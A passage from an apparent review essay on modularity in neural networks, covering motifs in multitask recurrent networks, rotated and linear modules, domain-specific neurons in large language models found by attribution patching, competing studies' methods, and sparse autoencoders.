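Modules may also correspond to computations that several tasks share, rather than to single tasks. Laura Driscoll, Krishna Shenoy and David Sussillo (2024) studied similar multitask networks and found that tasks shared what they call dynamical motifs. A recurrent network's activity at any moment is a point in a space with one axis per neuron, and the weights and the current input determine where the point moves next. A motif is a recurring pattern in this movement that carries out one computation. In a ring attractor, for example, the activity settles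 somewhere on a ring and stays there, which lets the network remember a direction. Other motifs rotate the activity, or send it towards one of two choices depending on which side of a boundary it is on.

Tasks that required the network to remember a direction all used the same ring attractor, and networks could learn new tasks quickly by reconfiguring motifs they already had. When the neurons' outputs had to be positive, separate clusters of neurons implemented the motifs, and deleting a cluster impaired the tasks that used its motif. Driscoll and colleagues describe the motif as a unit of computation between the neuron and the network, which makes it one of the most explicit proposals for an intermediate-scale unit. The definition of a motif doesn't require it to have its own neurons.

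The networks that Csordás and colleagues trained, by contrast, learned the same addition twice, perhaps because each sum had its own inputs and outputs. The multitask networks use the same ring of output neurons to indicate directions in every task, so they have more to gain from sharing computations across tasks.

There is also some evidence of reuse in animals. Life Science Network's *Flexible brain circuits can switch between different tasks* describes a 2026 study by Yuma Osako and colleagues, in which mice judged whether two tones were the same. A group of prefrontal neurons held a memory of the first tone while the mouse waited for the second, and then held the planned action. Neurons in the parietal cortex stored only the tone. Such recordings show that the same prefrontal cells carry both kinds of information at different times, but it is harder to establish whether they store both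 by the same mechanism, as a motif would require.

### Faces and objects

Neuron-level modules appear in some large networks. In 2022 Katharina Dobs, Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues trained an image classifier to recognise both individual faces and kinds of object, without building in any separation between the two. They ranked the filters in each layer (a filter is one neuron applied across the whole image) by how much the network's performance on each task depended on them. In the later layers, deleting the top face filters harmed face recognition much more than object recognition, and deleting the top object filters did the reverse. The two tasks largely shared the early layers.

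Networks trained only on objects were poor at recognising faces, and vice versa. The two tasks therefore seem to need different features, which may be why networks trained on both tasks separate them. Dobs and colleagues also found that the degree of separation varied across other categories, so we shouldn't expect every pair of visual tasks to behave like faces and objects.

Khosla and Wehbe (2026), in *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity*, trained networks from random weights to predict human brain activity from the images people were viewing. Some units became detectors for faces or for words, although the networks were given no category labels. This supports the existence of selective regions in the visual cortex. It is weaker evidence about networks in general, because these networks learned from the activity of brains that already had such regions.

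### What drives a neuron and what it affects

Task variance depends on when a neuron is active, while deletion reveals what the neuron does to the output. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, tested whether these two ways of defining a neuron's function lead to the same modules. They trained 270 small networks to recognise handwritten digits, kept the 249 that were at least 80% accurate, and measured the similarity of every pair of neurons in each 64-neuron hidden layer:

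| Measure | Two neurons are similar if | Looks at |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance | Their activities rise or fall together from image to image | What drives them |
| Input sensitivity | Changes to the same pixels affect both | What drives them |
| Output sensitivity | Changing either one affects the same outputs | What they affect |
| Loss Hessian | The effect of changing one on the network's error depends on the other | What they affect |

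Each measure also had a version that adjusts for how strongly individual neurons vary, making eight measures in total. Lange and colleagues then divided each layer into the groups that gave the highest modularity score Q.

The "upstream" measures, which are based on what drives neurons, mostly agreed with one another, and so did the "downstream" measures, which are based on what neurons affect. But contrary to the researchers' expectations, the two kinds of measure showed little agreement about which neurons belonged together.

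An upstream measure would group two neurons that both detect a vertical stroke, but a downstream measure might not if one raises the score for "1" and the other lowers the score for "0". In an untrained network, the weights into a neuron and the weights out of it are independent random numbers, so there is no reason to expect the two groupings to match. Lange and colleagues found the same mismatch in 500 untrained networks, and training reduced it only slightly. They note that recognising digits may have no useful modular solution, so the groupings might be closer in a network trained on a task with clear sub-tasks.

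The experiment also helps to explain why dropout made Filan and colleagues' networks more clusterable. Dropout raised Q more than either weight penalty did, but hardly changed the number of groups. Lange and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, because dropout can switch off any neuron during training and the network does better if other neurons do nearly the same thing. A group of near-copies scores well as a module even if it doesn't perform a distinct job.

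The dispute over cortical types rests largely on evidence about when cells fire, which Posani, Hirokawa, Raposo and their colleagues all used to sort them. A cortical region could show no distinct groups in any of their tests and still contain groups of cells that affect behaviour differently.

### Three nested kinds of module

Saha and colleagues apply the idea of rotated modules to trained networks. They take a layer's activity **h**, a list of *D* numbers, and multiply it by a matrix Q (not the modularity score) to get a new list of the same length:

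**z** = Q**h** = [z_A, z_B, z_rest]

The first block of numbers should serve function A, the second function B, and the third holds everything else. What counts as a module depends on which matrices are allowed:

| Kind of modularity | What Q may do | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Unit-level | Reorder the neurons (a permutation) | The functions use different neurons |
| Orthogonal | Rotate the space | The functions use perpendicular subspaces |
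| Linear | Rotate, stretch and skew it, within limits | The functions use different subspaces, at any angle |

Rotations here include reflections, so every permutation is a rotation. Every rotation is also an invertible linear map, so each kind of modularity includes the one before it. Saha and colleagues look for the strictest kind that a network satisfies.

Without the limit on stretching, a map could separate two directions that are almost the same and differ only by noise. The condition number of a map is its greatest stretch divided by its smallest, so a rotation has a condition number of 1. If two functions use single directions 45 degrees apart, a map needs a condition number of about 2.4 to make them perpendicular. For directions 5 degrees apart, it needs about 23.

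For the recurrent networks, Saha and colleagues trained Q together with two linear readouts, f_A and f_B, to minimise

error of f_A(z_A) on task A + error of f_B(z_B) on task B + a penalty that keeps Q within the allowed kind

They then ran the network on new trials. At every time step, they converted its activity with Q, set one block to zero, and converted the result back before the network continued. They scored the damage with a double dissociation index:

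DDI = min(target drops) − max(collateral drops), or 0 if that is negative

A target drop is the loss of accuracy on a task after removing that task's block, and a collateral drop is the loss after removing the other task's block. Taking the smaller target drop and the larger collateral drop means one strong effect can't make up for a weak one.

For example, they also trained networks to report either the motion or the colour of a noisy stimulus, depending on a cue:

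| Removed | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion block | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour block | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Everything else | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The target drops are 0.364 and 0.314, and the collateral drops are 0.036 and 0.026, so the index, the smaller target drop minus the larger collateral drop, is 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. A perfect dissociation can bring the index close to 1, but guessing scores 50% on this task, so a network reduced to guessing would lose only 0.37, and 0.28 is about three-quarters of that. Index values from tasks with different chance levels are therefore not directly comparable.

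### What the tanh networks contain

For Anti and DM1, which Saha and colleagues chose because they share no computation, the index was as follows:

| Modules defined by | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons, ranked by FTV | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

A network that picked a random direction would be right 20% of the time on these tasks, so a score much above 0.8 is unlikely. The softplus network came close to that with a rotation and did well even with groups of neurons. In the tanh network, deleting the neurons most specialised for one task impaired the other so much that the index was zero. Searching for a better set of neurons raised it only to 0.08, but a rotation or a linear map clearly separated the two tasks.

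The linear maps include every rotation, so the best linear map must score at least 0.73 in the softplus network. The search found one that scores only 0.70, so it must have been imperfect, and differences of a few hundredths mean little. The gap between 0.00 and 0.37 is far larger.

In the motion and colour networks, which also used tanh, neither groups of neurons nor rotations separated the two tasks across ten seeds. More general linear maps did, and the index stopped rising once each block had about 15 to 20 of the 256 dimensions.

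### Could the map have imposed the separation?

A rotation of 256 dimensions has 32,640 adjustable numbers, and a general linear map has 65,536. With that much freedom, an analyst might be able to split almost any network in two. The training objective doesn't directly reward a split, because it rewards each block for containing what its own task needs without penalising it for containing what the other task needs. But Saha and colleagues saved the map every 100 rounds of training and kept the one with the best score on a rough estimate of selective damage. The linear results for Anti and DM1 are also the best from all the block sizes and stretching limits they tried, and both choices favour high values.

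The best evidence that the method doesn't impose the split in these networks comes from pairs of tasks that ought not to separate, because both tasks require comparing two stimuli. One pair was DM1 and a version with a delay between the stimuli. Another was DM1 and a version in which the network must ignore a second set of stimuli. Saha and colleagues again took the best result from every setting of the linear map, but the index never exceeded 0.052 in the softplus network or 0.002 in the tanh network. So even with this generous selection, the method doesn't produce a dissociation for just any pair of tasks.

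The overlapping tasks did not dissociate, even though the network receives a separate cue for each one. This also counts against a simpler explanation of the double dissociations, that a block only holds the cue for its task. If that were so, removing the block would remove the information about which task to perform, and tasks would dissociate even if they shared all the later processing.

For the motion and colour networks, Saha and colleagues made two direct comparisons:

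| Map | Average index |
|---|---|
| Trained on the correct answers | 0.261 |
| Random, with the same amounts of stretching | 0.0009 |
| Trained on shuffled answers | 0.010 |

The shuffled answers are the more demanding control because the maps fitted to them went through the same optimisation. Together, the comparisons make it very unlikely that flexibility alone produced the split. Saha and colleagues did not run either comparison on the networks that learned 11 tasks, where the argument depends on the pairs that failed to separate.

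The function of each block is less certain. Motion and colour enter the network through separate inputs, so removing the motion block may be more like cutting off the motion input than removing a motion processor. The two tasks could still share the steps that turn evidence into a choice, which fits the finding that removing everything outside the two blocks hurt both tasks about equally. As in Plaut's reading network, the tasks' names may be the wrong labels for the two parts.

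Another result shows why it was important to interfere with the network. Using an older method, Saha and colleagues found the single direction that best predicted the strength of the motion signal and the one that best predicted colour. Each accounted for more than three-quarters of the variation in its signal, and the two were almost perpendicular. But removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, which suggests that the network may not need a direction even when a researcher can read information from it.

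### Content and style, syntax and meaning

Saha and colleagues' abstract also describes dissociations under ablation in vision and language models, but they measured only retrieval for those models. They did not remove a subspace from a running model to see which ability failed, and they list that test as a natural next step.

In the vision experiments, they repainted photographs in the styles of different artworks. They trained one block of **z** to give similar values to versions of the same scene in different styles, and another to give similar values to different scenes in the same style. For each test image, they then looked up its 99 nearest neighbours in each block. The style ratio compares how many neighbours shared the image's style in the style block and in the content block, and the content ratio does the same for content. A ratio of 1 means no separation. These are the results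 for Swin-Base, an image transformer:

| Map | Style ratio | Content ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 1.10 | 1.02 |
| Rotation | 7.23 | 2.56 |
| Linear map | 16.08 | 5.26 |

When the labels for content and style were shuffled, the ratios stayed near 1. The method also failed, as it should, to separate a digit image's content from the digit's category, since the content determines the category. In the ResNet family of classifiers, it also mostly failed to separate content from style. The linear map reached only 1.17 on both ratios in ResNet-50, so not every competent image classifier has this separation.

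For language, they trained the blocks on pairs of sentences with the same meaning or the same grammatical structure, and tested them on 627 new sentences. They ran two searches for each sentence, one for a single structural match among 70 paraphrases and one for a single paraphrase among 70 structural matches. In Pythia 410M, a small language model, the syntax block's advantage in finding the structural match was 0.33 with a permutation, 0.85 with a rotation and 0.94 with a linear map, where 0 is no advantage and 1 means that the meaning block never found it. The meaning block's advantage in finding the paraphrase was 0.16, 0.67 and 0.66. The second result is less impressive because paraphrases often share words, so a block could find them partly by vocabulary.

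These results show that a linear map can sort the information in a model's activations. The older method's motion and colour directions met a similar standard, but the network hardly depended on them. The training objective is also more demanding here than for the recurrent networks, because it directly trains the content block to ignore style. In GPT-2 XL, syntax and meaning were separable at every layer, as one would expect if both kinds of information are available throughout the model. This doesn't identify any place where the model processes one without the other.

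Saha and colleagues also used the blocks to predict human brain activity. The style block predicted activity in early visual areas better than the content block, while the content block was better for higher visual areas. In the language network, whose regions have not shown separate responses to syntax and word meaning, the meaning block predicted activity better than the syntax block. The model's complete activations predicted it better than either block, so neither block captures everything the language network represents.

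## Separate neurons for separate abilities in large language models

Saha and colleagues often had to rotate or stretch a network's activity to separate two functions, because the functions used the same neurons. Han and colleagues found that abilities such as grammar and arithmetic relied on largely different MLP neurons in large language models, so separating them required no such transformation. This division resembled the one neuroscientists have drawn in the human brain. Other searches in language models have found weaker divisions, or divisions that do not match human abilities.

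### Estimating which neurons a task needs

Han and colleagues tested six open models, with 24 to 123 billion weights, on 46 tasks. Eight tasks concern language, 20 formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), nine physical reasoning and nine social reasoning. In humans, each domain depends mainly on its own brain network, although many of these tasks have never been tried in a brain scanner.

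Every task consists of pairs of prompts that differ in a detail that changes the correct answer. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". A physical task is about an object that either floats or sinks, and a social one is about how somebody feels after winning or losing a competition.

Activation patching could test each neuron, but it would need a separate run for every one of the millions of MLP neurons in a large model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together, from one run on each prompt and one backward calculation like those in training. The score of neuron *i* is

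attributionᵢ = (zᵢ,original − zᵢ,alternative) × ∂L/∂zᵢ

Here z is the neuron's activation and L is the margin by which the model favors the correct answer over the alternative. The last term is how fast that margin changes as the activation rises. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2.0 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key", and each extra unit of activation widens the margin for "are" by 0.1. Its score is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.1 = 0.15. A neuron with the same difference in activation but no effect on the verb scores 0. The estimate assumes the margin changes linearly with the activation, so it can be wrong if the neuron's influence levels off between the two activations.

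Han and colleagues calculated the scores at the last token before the answer, summed them over all the pairs in a task, and kept the highest-scoring 0.1% of neurons. Scoring at that token favours neurons that help produce the answer. It may miss neurons that help parse the question, because these may be active several tokens earlier.

### Overlap within and between domains

To compare two tasks, Han and colleagues used the Jaccard index, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. They also ablated the neurons selected for one task while the model performed another. The table gives averages over the six models, with accuracy losses in percentage points:

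| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the domain | Accuracy lost on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| All task pairs | 12.9% | 3.0% | 25.9 | 2.5 |

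If two sets of equal size share a fraction *s* of their members, their Jaccard index is s/(2 − s). An index of 12.9% therefore means that the sets share about 23% of their members, and 3.0% means about 6%. Even within a domain, two tasks typically share less than a quarter of their top neurons.

The averages in the bottom row use the raw index and count every pair of tasks equally. Formal reasoning accounts for 190 of the 290 pairs within domains, so it dominates the within-domain averages. If each domain counts equally, the overlap within domains falls to 11.4%, and the ablation losses become 19.1 points within domains and 2.4 across. The difference between within-domain and cross-domain results remains, but much of its size comes from arithmetic, logic and code.

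Many of the tasks are also close variants. Adding two numbers written in digits and adding two numbers written in words count as separate tasks, and seven of the nine physical tasks share a prompt template. Han and colleagues report that less similar tasks within one domain, such as arithmetic and code, still share substantially more neurons than tasks from different domains. So the close variants probably raise the average but don't explain the whole effect.

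### How much overlap would chance produce?

Two random sets that each contain 0.1% of a model's neurons share, on average, 0.1% of their members, so their expected Jaccard index is about 0.001/(2 − 0.001), or 0.05%. The 3.0% overlap between domains is 60 times that. In Llama-3.1-70B, each set has about 2,300 neurons. Two random sets would share two or three of them, while tasks from different domains share about 150 and tasks from the same domain about 480. The sets for different domains are therefore largely distinct, but they overlap far more than they would by chance.

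This baseline is too low because it spreads the random neurons over the whole model. The critical neurons for all four domains lie mostly in the middle and later layers, and sets concentrated in the same layers will share more neurons by chance. A fair baseline would draw the same number of random neurons from each layer as the real sets have in that layer. If two tasks have nₗ and mₗ neurons in layer *l*, and each layer has *N* neurons, the expected number of shared neurons is the sum of nₗmₗ/N over all layers.

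Han and colleagues did not make this comparison, but we can estimate how much it could matter. If both sets lay in the same quarter of the layers and were evenly spread there, the expected index would rise to only about 0.2%. To reach 3.0% this way, both sets would have to lie within one or two of the 80 layers. The extra overlap more likely comes from neurons that matter to many kinds of prediction, such as the four that Shilov and colleagues found.

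The distribution of neurons across layers could also exaggerate the separation between domains. Language neurons are common in the early layers, where the other domains have few, so language would overlap less with other domains even if neurons within each layer were not specialized. The study's significance test, which shuffles the domain labels of the tasks, shows that the labels matter but does not correct for which layers the neurons are in.

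The result also depends on how many neurons count as critical:

| Neurons kept per task | Overlap within domains | Overlap between domains | Ratio | Expected for random sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 | 0.03% |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 | 0.05% |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 | 0.5% |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 | 2.6% |

The ratio falls partly because random sets also overlap more as they grow. The rest of the fall suggests that specialisation is strongest at the very top of the ranking.

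### What the ablations show

For each ordered pair of tasks, Han and colleagues ran the model on the second task and set the neurons selected for the first to the activations they would have had on the alternative prompt. Neurons from other domains are a demanding control because the sets are the same size and consist of neurons that are important for something, whereas most random neurons do very little.

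The language and formal reasoning neurons show a clear double dissociation. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where disabling the neurons impaired performance more within the domain than outside it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The size of the damage depends heavily on the replacement value. Activations from the alternative prompt do more than remove information, since they push the model towards the wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, Han and colleagues also tried replacing the activations with zero or with an average. These are the points of accuracy lost on other tasks in the same domain:

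| Domain | Alternative prompt | Average | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

Replacing the values of a domain's neurons with zeros or averages still did 2.5 to 13 times as much damage inside the domain as outside it, though the model mostly still worked. Misleading information in these neurons can change an answer, but the model can often answer correctly without any information from them.

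Zeroing neurons can also reveal a dependence that the main test misses. A neuron that handles the grammar of an arithmetic question might behave identically for 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. Swapping in its activation from the other question would then change nothing, even if arithmetic depended on the neuron. Setting the language neurons to zero would expose such a dependence, but it lowered scores on tasks in other domains by only 0.7 points.

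In one informal demonstration, Qwen2.5-32B was asked to explain how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. With the top 5% of language neurons set to zero, it got the physics right but made grammatical errors. It wrote grammatical sentences with wrong conclusions when the physical reasoning neurons were set to zero instead.

### Wording, answers and the GPT-2 control

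Han and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to sort the tasks into four groups by neuron overlap, and the groups largely matched the four domains. The agreement was 0.78 on a scale where 1 is identical and 0 is chance. Because they fixed the number of groups in advance, this result does not show that the tasks naturally fall into four groups.

The researchers also tested whether the grouping arises because tasks in the same domain use similar words. When the same algorithm sorted the tasks by prompt similarity, agreement with the domains was only 0.39 for the best of four measures, which compares the meanings of whole sentences. Domain still predicted neuron overlap after the researchers adjusted for each measure. The estimated effect was much smaller after adjusting for sentence meaning (0.14) than for the other three measures (0.38 to 0.47), so similar content probably explains some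 of the overlap.

These checks cover the prompts but not the answers. All the arithmetic tasks and many of the code tasks end in a number, so the two groups might share neurons that simply make number tokens more likely. Lad and colleagues found many neurons of this kind in the later layers of language models. This explanation works less well for the physical tasks, whose answers range from "floats" to "melt".

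GPT-2 small, another control, got both versions of a question right 77% of the time on the language tasks, but only 3 to 9% of the time on the three kinds of reasoning. That is worse than the 25% expected from guessing, because the model usually preferred the same answer to both versions. Overlap within domains was still 2.7 times the overlap between domains, but most of this difference came from the language tasks. Without them, the ratio fell to 1.6, barely distinguishable from chance.

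Han and colleagues conclude that the modular pattern depends on a model's ability to do the tasks and is not an artifact of the prompts or method. The GPT-2 control supports this, but GPT-2 differs from the other models in more than ability. It has only 36,864 MLP neurons, so its top 0.1% is 37 neurons per task, and overlaps between such small sets are noisy. A large model saved early in training, before it could reason, would be a closer comparison. An untrained model would also be useful, since Pochinkov and colleagues found apparent organisation in a model with random weights.

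### Circuits for grammar and for everything else

In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) looked for a similar division between language and other abilities. They found much less overlap among language tasks than they would have expected from the human language network. They compared tasks that test the form of language, which they call formal, with tasks that use language for something else. The formal tasks included subject-verb agreement, plurals of invented words and naming the category a rose belongs to. The others included recalling capitals and tracking which object is in which box.

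They studied five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The units they selected were the connections between a model's components, with each attention head and each entire MLP layer counting as one component. They used a form of attribution patching that averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts, which makes the straight-line assumption less of a problem. For each task, they then found the smallest set of top-ranked connections that reproduced at least 85% of the model's performance when everything else carried activations from the altered prompt. They measured this by faithfulness:

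F = (circuit's score − score with everything altered) / (intact model's score − score with everything altered)

The resulting circuits contained between 0.71% and 3.00% of all connections, averaged over the models. The median Jaccard index was 0.15 for pairs of formal tasks, 0.11 for pairs of functional tasks, and 0.11 for mixed pairs. These overlaps are well above those of random circuits, but knowing that two tasks are formal is little help in predicting whether their circuits will overlap. Similarity between particular tasks mattered more. The circuits for naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country had an index of 0.43, and those for three tasks that involve keeping track of people or objects averaged 0.27.

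Hanna and colleagues also ran each circuit on the other tasks. A circuit for one formal task had a median faithfulness of 0.11 on another formal task, compared with 0.01 or 0.05 when the two tasks came from different groups. When they clustered tasks by which circuits could perform them, the five formal tasks ended up together. They explain the discrepancy with the overlap results by noting that overlap counts all connections equally, while performance depends mostly on the important ones. The formal tasks may share a few of these important connections. Still, a faithfulness of 0.11 means a circuit for one formal task recovers only about a tenth of the model's performance on another, which is weak evidence for a language module.

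Every circuit included every MLP layer, and most of the connections common to all circuits ran between MLP layers. Removing those common connections shrank the circuits by half or more, but the median overlap between tasks fell only from 0.11 to 0.10. So this "MLP backbone" does not account for all the overlap.

### Selecting units by what they respond to

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, tested language models the way neuroscientists locate the human language network, by comparing responses to sentences with responses to made-up words. Each unit was one number in the list that a transformer layer passes on, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had 131,072 units. They selected the units whose activations were most reliably higher for sentences.

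Ablating the top 1% severely impaired all ten models the researchers tested this way. Given "The quick brown fox", Mistral 7B produced little except repetitions of "fool", but it still produced the familiar ending when a random 1% of units were ablated instead. Ablating even 0.125% of the language units clearly reduced scores on grammar tests. When the researchers used similar contrasts to look for reasoning and social units, they found specialised reasoning units in only three of the ten models and specialised social units in only four.

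Hanna and colleagues object that a few units in these lists have activations up to 20 times larger than the rest, and that zeroing those units can wreck a model regardless of their function. A contrast between conditions could easily select these units, which a random sample would usually miss. AlKhamissi and colleagues ranked units by a t-value, which does not increase just because all of a unit's activations are large, so the objection to the selection is weaker than it seems. But output like Mistral's, which only repeats one word, suggests a general collapse rather than a loss of grammar alone.

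A larger follow-up found weaker evidence for separate reasoning units. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) looked for these units by contrasting stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs, and hard sums with easy ones. In 11 language models and five models that also process images, ablating the top 1% of units from these contrasts did not reduce performance significantly more than ablating random units or the least active ones. On one mathematics test, ablating the least active units did the most harm. Ablating the mathematics units even impaired social reasoning more than ablating the social units did.

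The stimulus sets were small, with only ten stories of each kind, and Jamaa and colleagues suggest broadening them. Selecting units by their responses may be a deeper problem. Lange and colleagues found that grouping neurons by what drives them gives different groups from grouping them by what they affect, and a unit that responds strongly to hard sums may not help solve them. Attribution patching, by contrast, requires both a difference in activation and an effect on the answer.

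### Larger units and imposed modules

In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) worked at a much coarser scale. Their "modules" are whole weight matrices, such as one of the three in an MLP layer, in models with about 7 billion parameters. They asked ChatGPT which cognitive skills each question in 174 multiple-choice datasets required. They then pruned a model separately for each dataset and recorded how much of each matrix remained. They combined the skill labels with the pruning results to give each matrix a skill profile, and used community detection to group matrices with similar profiles.

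The communities had different mixtures of skills. But when Bhandari and colleagues grouped the skills by the matrices they relied on, the groups did not match standard categories such as memory, language and social cognition. Further training on a set of skills also had no clear advantage when it changed only the matching community rather than an equal number of random matrices. A sparse set of specialised neurons would be almost undetectable at this scale, because thousands of other neurons share the same matrix. The link between skills and matrices is also indirect, since two skills that often occur in the same datasets will have similar profiles even if the model handles them separately.

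Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, did not start from human categories. They sorted the neurons and the input texts of Qwen2.5 models into matching groups, so that each group of neurons was unusually active on its own group of texts. Their algorithm maximises

average activation within the groups × a score for balanced group sizes

With 10 groups, the modules appeared to correspond to subjects such as programming, mathematics and writing. With 20, the writing module split into creative, formal and professional writing.

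The algorithm puts every neuron in exactly one group, keeps the sizes balanced and returns as many groups as the researchers request. The method therefore rules out overlap, and it was designed to produce high activity within the groups. A better test was whether the average activity of each module could identify the type of text. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a simple classifier was right 82% of the time with 20 modules and 80% of the time with 20 groups from a version of ordinary k-means, so quite different divisions carry nearly the same information. We cannot tell whether the modules have separate functions, because the main paper reports no ablations and no comparison with an untrained network.

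### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Units | Selection | Parameters | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | MLP neurons | Top 0.1% by estimated effect | 24–123 billion | Four human domains |
| Hanna and colleagues | Connections between components | Enough for 85% of performance | 2–8 billion | Weak in overlap, clearer in transfer |
| AlKhamissi and colleagues | Numbers in layer outputs | Up to 1%, by response | Up to 13 billion | Language in all models, reasoning in a few |
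| Jamaa and colleagues | Numbers in layer outputs | Top 1%, by response | 3–90 billion | No reliable one for mathematics or social reasoning |
| Bhandari and colleagues | Weight matrices | By survival after pruning | About 7 billion | Communities unlike human categories |
| Yu and colleagues | MLP neurons | All, by activation | 1.5–7 billion | As many modules as requested |

The results of the two studies that use attribution patching differ mostly for tasks from different groups. The index between two language tasks was 9.9% for neurons in one study and 15% for connections in the other, but between language and other abilities it was 1.0% for neurons and 11% for connections.

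The choice of units could explain much of that gap. Hanna and colleagues' graph treats each MLP layer as a single component, although a layer in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model contains 14,336 neurons. Two tasks could use entirely different neurons in a layer and still share all its connections in the graph. Hanna and colleagues also repeated their analysis with what they call neurons, but these are the individual numbers in each component's output, and thousands of MLP neurons contribute to each number. They therefore did not test the units in which Han and colleagues found the division.

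The threshold for including units also affects how specialised a circuit appears. A circuit that has to reproduce 85% of a model's performance must include many moderately important units, which are less specialised. When Han and colleagues kept 5% of neurons, overlap within domains was only 1.4 times the overlap between domains. The ratio of 0.15 to 0.11 is also about 1.4. This match may be a coincidence, since the units differ, but it shows that the two sets of results could describe the same kind of network.

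The choice of tasks probably contributes too. Five of the eight language tasks in the study by Han and colleagues test agreement, for example between a subject and its verb, compared with two of the five formal tasks in the other study. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) found in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* that agreement tasks share units, so a set with more of them should look more unified.

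The effect of model size is harder to judge because no capable small model is available for comparison. Among the six large models, the ratio of overlap within domains to overlap between them ranges from 3.5 to 5.9 and does not rise with size. Size cannot explain why Jamaa and colleagues failed to find reasoning units, because they tested four of the same six models. The choice of units and the way of selecting them are more likely causes.

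A useful next experiment would apply the neuron-level method to the ten tasks and five small models of Hanna and colleagues. If language separated from the other tasks, Hanna and colleagues' result would be due more to their units and threshold than to their tasks or models. Repeating the analysis with enough neurons to reach 85% faithfulness would then distinguish the effects of the units and the threshold. If language did not separate, running the same ten tasks on the large models would show whether model size explained the difference.

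None of this would show that the human domains are the right way to group the tasks. To test the grouping, researchers could vary domain and format independently. For example, they could ask arithmetic, physical and social questions that all use one template and require a "yes" or "no" answer, then ask questions from each domain in several formats. This could distinguish neurons specialised for a domain, whose activity should depend on the subject of the question, from neurons that produce a type of answer, whose activity should depend on the format.

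### Do the critical neurons form a part?

The neurons that Han and colleagues identified pass some demanding tests. Ablating them causes selective damage. The pattern of overlap between tasks is also similar in all six models (an average rank correlation of 0.70), which is a reasonable form of recurrence.

However, the method returns a separate set of neurons for each task, and two sets from one domain share only about a quarter of their members. Nobody has identified a single group that serves formal reasoning as a whole. The sets also have no obvious boundary, because the difference between domains shrinks steadily as the sets grow. Simon's definition also requires the members of a part to interact mainly with one another, but the method ranks neurons only by their effect on the answer, so the neurons in a set might not influence one another at all.

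It is also unknown whether these neurons are enough to perform a task. Shilov and colleagues tested this for their much smaller groups. The circuits of Hanna and colleagues meet a similar requirement, but they overlap much more between abilities. So far, nobody has shown that any set is both enough to perform a task and clearly separate from the sets for other abilities.

The present evidence therefore supports specialised populations of neurons better than it supports bounded parts like organs. To test for a bounded part, researchers could use half of the tasks in each domain to choose one group of neurons, and the other half to test it. Ablating the group should selectively impair performance on the held-out tasks, and keeping it should preserve that performance when most other MLP neurons are removed. Neurons in the group should also affect one another more than equally important neurons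 from the same layers do. A group could fail these tests even if the ability had its own subspace.

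## Maps drawn by clustering features and token responses

Han and colleagues chose 46 tasks before they looked at any neurons, so they could find only neurons that matter for those tasks. A network's largest divisions might not match any task on a researcher's list. Other researchers therefore record how a model responds to ordinary text, group the responses by similarity, and only then look for what the members of each group have in common. They still have to choose what to group. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) groups features by when they are active, and *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) groups tokens by how the model's attention heads respond to them.

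### How a sparse autoencoder makes a dictionary

Superposition spreads features across shared neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that tries to recover them. Researchers train it on the activations of one layer while the language model's own weights stay fixed. Its encoder turns an activation vector **x** into a longer list of coefficients f₁ to fₘ, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds **x** from them as closely as it can:

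**x** ≈ **b** + f₁**d**₁ + f₂**d**₂ + … + fₘ**d**ₘ

Each **d** is a direction in activation space, **b** is a fixed offset, and the full set of directions is called a dictionary. Training reduces

squared error of the reconstruction + λ × number of non-zero coefficients

where λ sets the price of using another feature. Some versions penalise the sum of the coefficients instead, and others (called TopK) keep only a fixed number of the largest ones. To interpret a feature, researchers read the passages where its coefficient is highest.

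The formula rewards accurate reconstruction from few features and has no term for meaning. Researchers hope the directions found this way are the ones the model itself uses.

### Lobes of code and prose

Li and colleagues took a dictionary of about 16,000 features for the twelfth layer of Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google. On average, 41 of the features are active at each token. The researchers ran 50,000 documents through the model, split each one into at most four blocks of 256 tokens, and counted how often each pair of features was active somewhere in the same block.

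They tried five ways of turning these counts into a measure of similarity. The most successful was the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation for yes-or-no data:

φ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

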